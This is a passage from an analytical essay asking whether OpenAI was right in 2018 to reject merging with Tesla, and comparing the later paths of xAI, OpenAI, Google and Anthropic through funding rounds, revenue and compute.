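The most ambitious hardware from this effort was Dojo, a supercomputer designed around Tesla's own chips to train driving software on video from its cars. Tesla presented it in 2021. In August 2025 Musk disbanded the team and called the second version "an evolutionary dead end". He announced in January 2026 that Tesla would restart the project, but the company's mid-2026 list of its training computers includes only Cortex 1 and Cortex 2. The first Cortex had about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips when Tesla finished building it at the end of 2024. So Tesla became a large user of AI hardware, but it bought that hardware from the same supplier as many other AI companies.

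Tesla uses these computers for cars and humanoid robots, and says Cortex 2 supports software for both. The chatbot in its cars, Grok, comes from xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023. At the trial, Musk testified that Tesla was not currently working on AGI, although he had recently posted that Tesla would achieve it. He also said he did not think he had seriously recruited anyone from OpenAI to Tesla except Karpathy, who he said had already decided to leave. Adi Robertson reported this testimony in the same live coverage as Lawler's *Here's how Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima ended up* (2026). Musk had a reason to play down any competition with OpenAI, since its lawyers were accusing him of trying to weaken it, but Tesla's own description of its work is consistent with his testimony that it was not working on AGI.

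### xAI as a partial test

Musk set up xAI, his laboratory to compete with OpenAI and Google, outside Tesla, and his rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, ended up paying for his AI research. Tesla agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI in January 2026. SpaceX bought xAI a month later, and in June SpaceX sold shares to the public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to Landymore (2026), in *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX*.

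xAI gives some idea of what Musk's money could achieve without OpenAI's team. It has not put him in the lead. In March 2026 Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. On the witness stand he called it the smallest of the main AI developers, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese. In August SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, for $60 billion, about twice Tesla's free cash flow over eight years. According to Pearl (2026), in *Not 'Used to Losing'*, Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and needed them to catch up. That remark comes from The Information, which relied on five anonymous insiders, but it fits what Musk had already said in public.

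xAI had enough computing power. By November 2026 SpaceX was renting out its computers for billions of dollars to Anthropic and to Google, the company Musk had wanted to counterbalance. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026) reports that Musk admitted in a private message that SpaceX could not compete with its AI rivals. This is further evidence against Karpathy's suspicion that compute might be sufficient.

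Musk also tried to bring Tesla and the AI business together. In October 2026 he told analysts that committees of directors from Tesla and SpaceX were discussing a merger, which he thought made sense because both companies depend on AI. The committees ended the talks on 7 December after failing to agree on terms, including the valuation, according to the Associated Press's *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger talks* (2026). Investors and advisers had expected Tesla's shareholders to want a premium of around 20 percent. Musk has only about a fifth of the votes at Tesla and had to stay out of the negotiations because he was on both sides. Attaching OpenAI to Tesla in 2018 would have been a far smaller deal but would have raised the same questions about price and conflicts of interest.

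### What would a merged company have done?

These results don't show whether OpenAI was right to turn down the merger, because neither company tried what Karpathy proposed. Tesla worked on self-driving without OpenAI, whose expertise was supposed to speed it up. Perhaps Sutskever and his colleagues would have solved the problem years earlier. But Waymo has expanded slowly even with Alphabet's money, which is a reason to doubt that good researchers were all Tesla was missing.

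xAI started in 2023, more than seven years after OpenAI and after ChatGPT had made the field crowded and expensive. It had to hire its researchers in that market, whereas a merged company would have begun in 2018 with one of the best teams in the world. If xAI's trouble was a late start or poor organisation, it tells us little about how that team would have done with Musk's backing.

No one can know how many of OpenAI's researchers would have stayed, either. OpenAI later wrote that the team did not want to work at Tesla, and a laboratory that lost its best people in the merger might have looked a lot like xAI. Those who stayed would have had a self-driving car to finish, so the researchers behind the first GPT model might have been working on Autopilot instead. Karpathy warned that building a product would distract an independent OpenAI from its research, but his own plan also began with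 a product, which Tesla is still working on almost nine years later.

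## How did OpenAI raise the money without Tesla, and does it now rival Google?

OpenAI raised the money by becoming the kind of business Karpathy had advised against, with Microsoft as its main backer in the early years. It now competes with Google on model quality and number of users, but it has never made a profit.

### A company with a ceiling on returns

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, which could sell stakes to investors and give stakes to staff. It expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. The nonprofit's board kept control of the company. First-round investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and any return above that would go to the nonprofit.

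A cap that high would deter few investors, since it would limit their returns only if OpenAI became enormously valuable. Musk saw the announcement in advance, and OpenAI reports that his only comment was to ask OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in the company. When Musk complained in October 2022, Altman replied that "we saw no alternative to a structure change" given the capital OpenAI needed. He added that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

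The caps on investors' returns lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. Investors now hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company and kept the right to appoint its directors. Microsoft held about 27 percent.

### Microsoft pays first

Karpathy's email did not mention Microsoft, although OpenAI already had a relationship with it. In September 2016, while Karpathy was still at OpenAI, Altman sent Musk Microsoft's offer of $60 million of compute for $10 million (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). By the end of 2018, OpenAI was renting compute from Google, and Altman was negotiating a move to Microsoft.

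Microsoft was hesitant at first. In internal emails from 2018, which came out in the Musk case, its executives doubted that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough or that its research would help Microsoft. They also worried that OpenAI would go to Amazon if they refused. By June 2019, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was more worried about Google. He told Satya Nadella, the chief executive, that Microsoft was several years behind its competitors in large-scale machine learning. Google's lead, which Karpathy had treated as the reason OpenAI would struggle, was a reason for Microsoft to fund it.

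The main investments are listed below. The companies did not publish the 2021 and 2023 amounts, so those come from press reports. The figures for the latest round come from Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

| Date | Main investors | Amount | Valuation of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft | $1 billion | not published |
| 2021 | Microsoft | about $2 billion | not published |
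| January 2023 | Microsoft | about $10 billion | not published |
| October 2024 | Thrive Capital and others | $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| March 2025 | SoftBank and others | up to $40 billion | $300 billion |
| March 2026 | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and others | $122 billion | $852 billion |

Investors committed twice as much in the March 2026 round as in all earlier rounds combined. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, had changed their minds.

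### Musk's zero percent

Musk repeated his warning on 26 December 2018, ten months after leaving the board. He wrote that without "a dramatic change in execution and resources," the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He compared OpenAI to Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX, and ended by saying he really hoped he was wrong.

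Musk's 0 percent applied only if OpenAI carried on as it was, though people often quote it as a failed prediction. OpenAI changed course eleven weeks later, when it announced the capped-profit company, and Microsoft invested its first billion in July. OpenAI's later success therefore doesn't refute him, but it doesn't prove him right either, since nobody can know how OpenAI would have done if it had stayed a nonprofit. It would have had very little money, though, and judging by the case for compute, it would probably have fallen behind.

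The forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because Musk did not define a "dramatic change" and could count whatever OpenAI did to succeed as one.

His claim that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately" is easier to test, and it was wrong. Microsoft had invested about $3 billion by the time ChatGPT came out, nearly four years after his message, which averages less than a billion a year. OpenAI did not get the first of that money until mid-2019. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's managers were treating it as a serious threat to their search business. OpenAI had therefore become relevant to Google with less money than he said it needed, although it did need billions a year after that to stay at the frontier.

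### Were Karpathy's objections to a for-profit right?

Karpathy expected a for-profit OpenAI to attract plenty of investment, but he had doubts about what would follow. He was right that a product would take a long time. OpenAI first sold access to its models in June 2020, almost two and a half years after his email, and released ChatGPT almost two and a half years after that. But Microsoft was willing to fund OpenAI in the meantime.

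He also warned that building a product "from scratch" would take attention away from research. This mostly didn't happen the way he described, because OpenAI's product came out of its research. ChatGPT was a language model with a chat window, released as a "research preview". Serving customers also left plenty of compute for research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and roughly $2 billion on running models for users.

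Some of the researchers saw it differently. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. This is good evidence that commercial work crowded out some safety research, but it has little bearing on Karpathy's worry that OpenAI would lose to Google.

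Karpathy's warning about investors has held up best. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. In 2025 SoftBank made half of its planned investment round conditional on OpenAI restructuring by the end of the year. That April, twelve former employees asked the court in Musk's case to let them argue that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission. In May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, so regulators could still push back against the investors.

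The need for revenue has also changed the product. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT, which Altman had once called a "last resort" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Altman argues that no other structure could have raised enough money, and this is hard to dismiss given how little the nonprofit had collected in donations. His argument explains why OpenAI took investors' money, but it doesn't show that their influence has been harmless.

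### Apple and Amazon

Karpathy ruled out both companies because of "incompatible company DNA". He looks wrong about Amazon, which has become one of OpenAI's largest backers. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years, and in February 2026 Amazon promised to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $35 billion of that subject to conditions.

Apple's case fits his view better. Apple added ChatGPT to Siri, its voice assistant, in late 2024, but did not invest in OpenAI. In January 2026 it chose Google's Gemini models as the basis for a new Siri.

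Neither company tried Karpathy's idea of absorbing OpenAI and paying for its research out of profits. Amazon and OpenAI might well have clashed inside a single company, but OpenAI could take Amazon's money without joining it. Karpathy seems to have assumed that a rich partner would have to own OpenAI, and this was a bigger mistake than leaving Microsoft off his list.

### OpenAI and Google at the end of 2026

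The top-ranked AI model changes every few weeks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led one index of AI models in late October, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). By late November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. By this measure, OpenAI clearly competes with Google, and neither company has a lasting lead.

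OpenAI probably has more users, but the two companies count them differently. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September. Google reported in October that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Gemini's weekly figure must be lower, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once a month. But Google's figure doesn't cover the AI-written answers in its search engine.

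The financial gap is much larger. The figures below are for July to September 2026. Alphabet's come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Anthropic's figures and OpenAI's revenue come from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Radar Digital cites the Financial Times for OpenAI's loss.

| Company | Revenue | Operating result |
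|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $127.6 billion | $40.6 billion profit |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | about $13.5 billion loss |

OpenAI is private, and the press got its figures from documents and unnamed insiders. Its loss includes the cost of paying staff in shares, and was $10.9 billion by OpenAI's own adjusted measure. Revenue isn't fully comparable either, as Dina notes, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

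Alphabet earned more from its operations in three months than the $35 billion in revenue OpenAI expects for all of 2026. Most of Alphabet's money still comes from search and advertising, but in that quarter Google's cloud business alone made an operating profit of $11.1 billion, more than OpenAI's entire revenue. Karpathy described this advantage in 2018, and Google can still afford AI even though it now costs the company far more than it did then.

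### Anthropic did it too

Anthropic also reached the frontier without a carmaker, which suggests that OpenAI's success was not just luck. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, three years after Karpathy's email, and it overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is more than two and a half times the free cash flow Tesla produced in eight years.

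Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that Anthropic had revenue of $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $4.6 billion in all of 2025. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of the year, but much of that was a one-off charge, and its operating loss in the third quarter was small.

It is not a fully independent test, however, because Anthropic's founders had learned to train large models at OpenAI and started their company after OpenAI had shown investors what such models could do. Google and Amazon have both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Google's parent, Alphabet, recorded a gain of $99 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on its shares in companies including Anthropic and SpaceX, according to *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google, which Karpathy saw only as a competitor, has also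 helped fund one of its strongest rivals and made a great deal of money by doing so.

### Is the money sustainable?

Karpathy's last line was about "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade". OpenAI has arguably reached that scale, since its March 2026 round came to about two thirds of the $175 billion to $185 billion that Alphabet was then planning to invest that year. But Alphabet can fund most of such a sum from its own business again the next year, while OpenAI has to ask investors.

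OpenAI has never come close to covering its costs. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. According to Radar Digital, The Information reported in December that OpenAI could use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Revenue has grown very fast, and Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, quotes Brockman as saying that most of it now comes from business customers. But growth may have stalled in the autumn. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and below OpenAI's internal projections. The article gives no source for these figures.

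Investors have become more cautious. In September OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It cut the target to about $20 billion in October after some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). It had received about $11 billion by early November. The new valuation of $1.25 trillion is still almost 50% higher than in March, so investors objected to the price but still had faith in the company.

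OpenAI's spending commitments are large relative to its revenue. In November 2025, Altman put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and three months later the company was giving investors a target of around $600 billion by 2030. At annual sales of $50 billion, even the lower figure equals twelve years of revenue. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts Alphabet's commitments at $1.08 trillion, but that is only about two years of its revenue.

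The expense is also straining Google, whose parent, Alphabet, had negative cash flow in the third quarter, according to *הכנסות גוגל זינקו ב-25%, אבל המניה צנחה ב-10%* (מנדזיצקי, 2026), an article on the Israeli site Gadgety. A profitable company can have negative cash flow when it is building quickly, and Alphabet could build more slowly and still make money. OpenAI would probably lose customers to its rivals if it cut back on training new models, and it has no older business to support it in the meantime.

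Karpathy's decade has almost fourteen months left. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in the first half of 2027, and Anthropic's sale suggests OpenAI could raise a very large sum. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion that year, three times the 2026 estimate. Even if it reaches that figure, it expects to spend tens of billions of dollars more than it earns as the deadline approaches.
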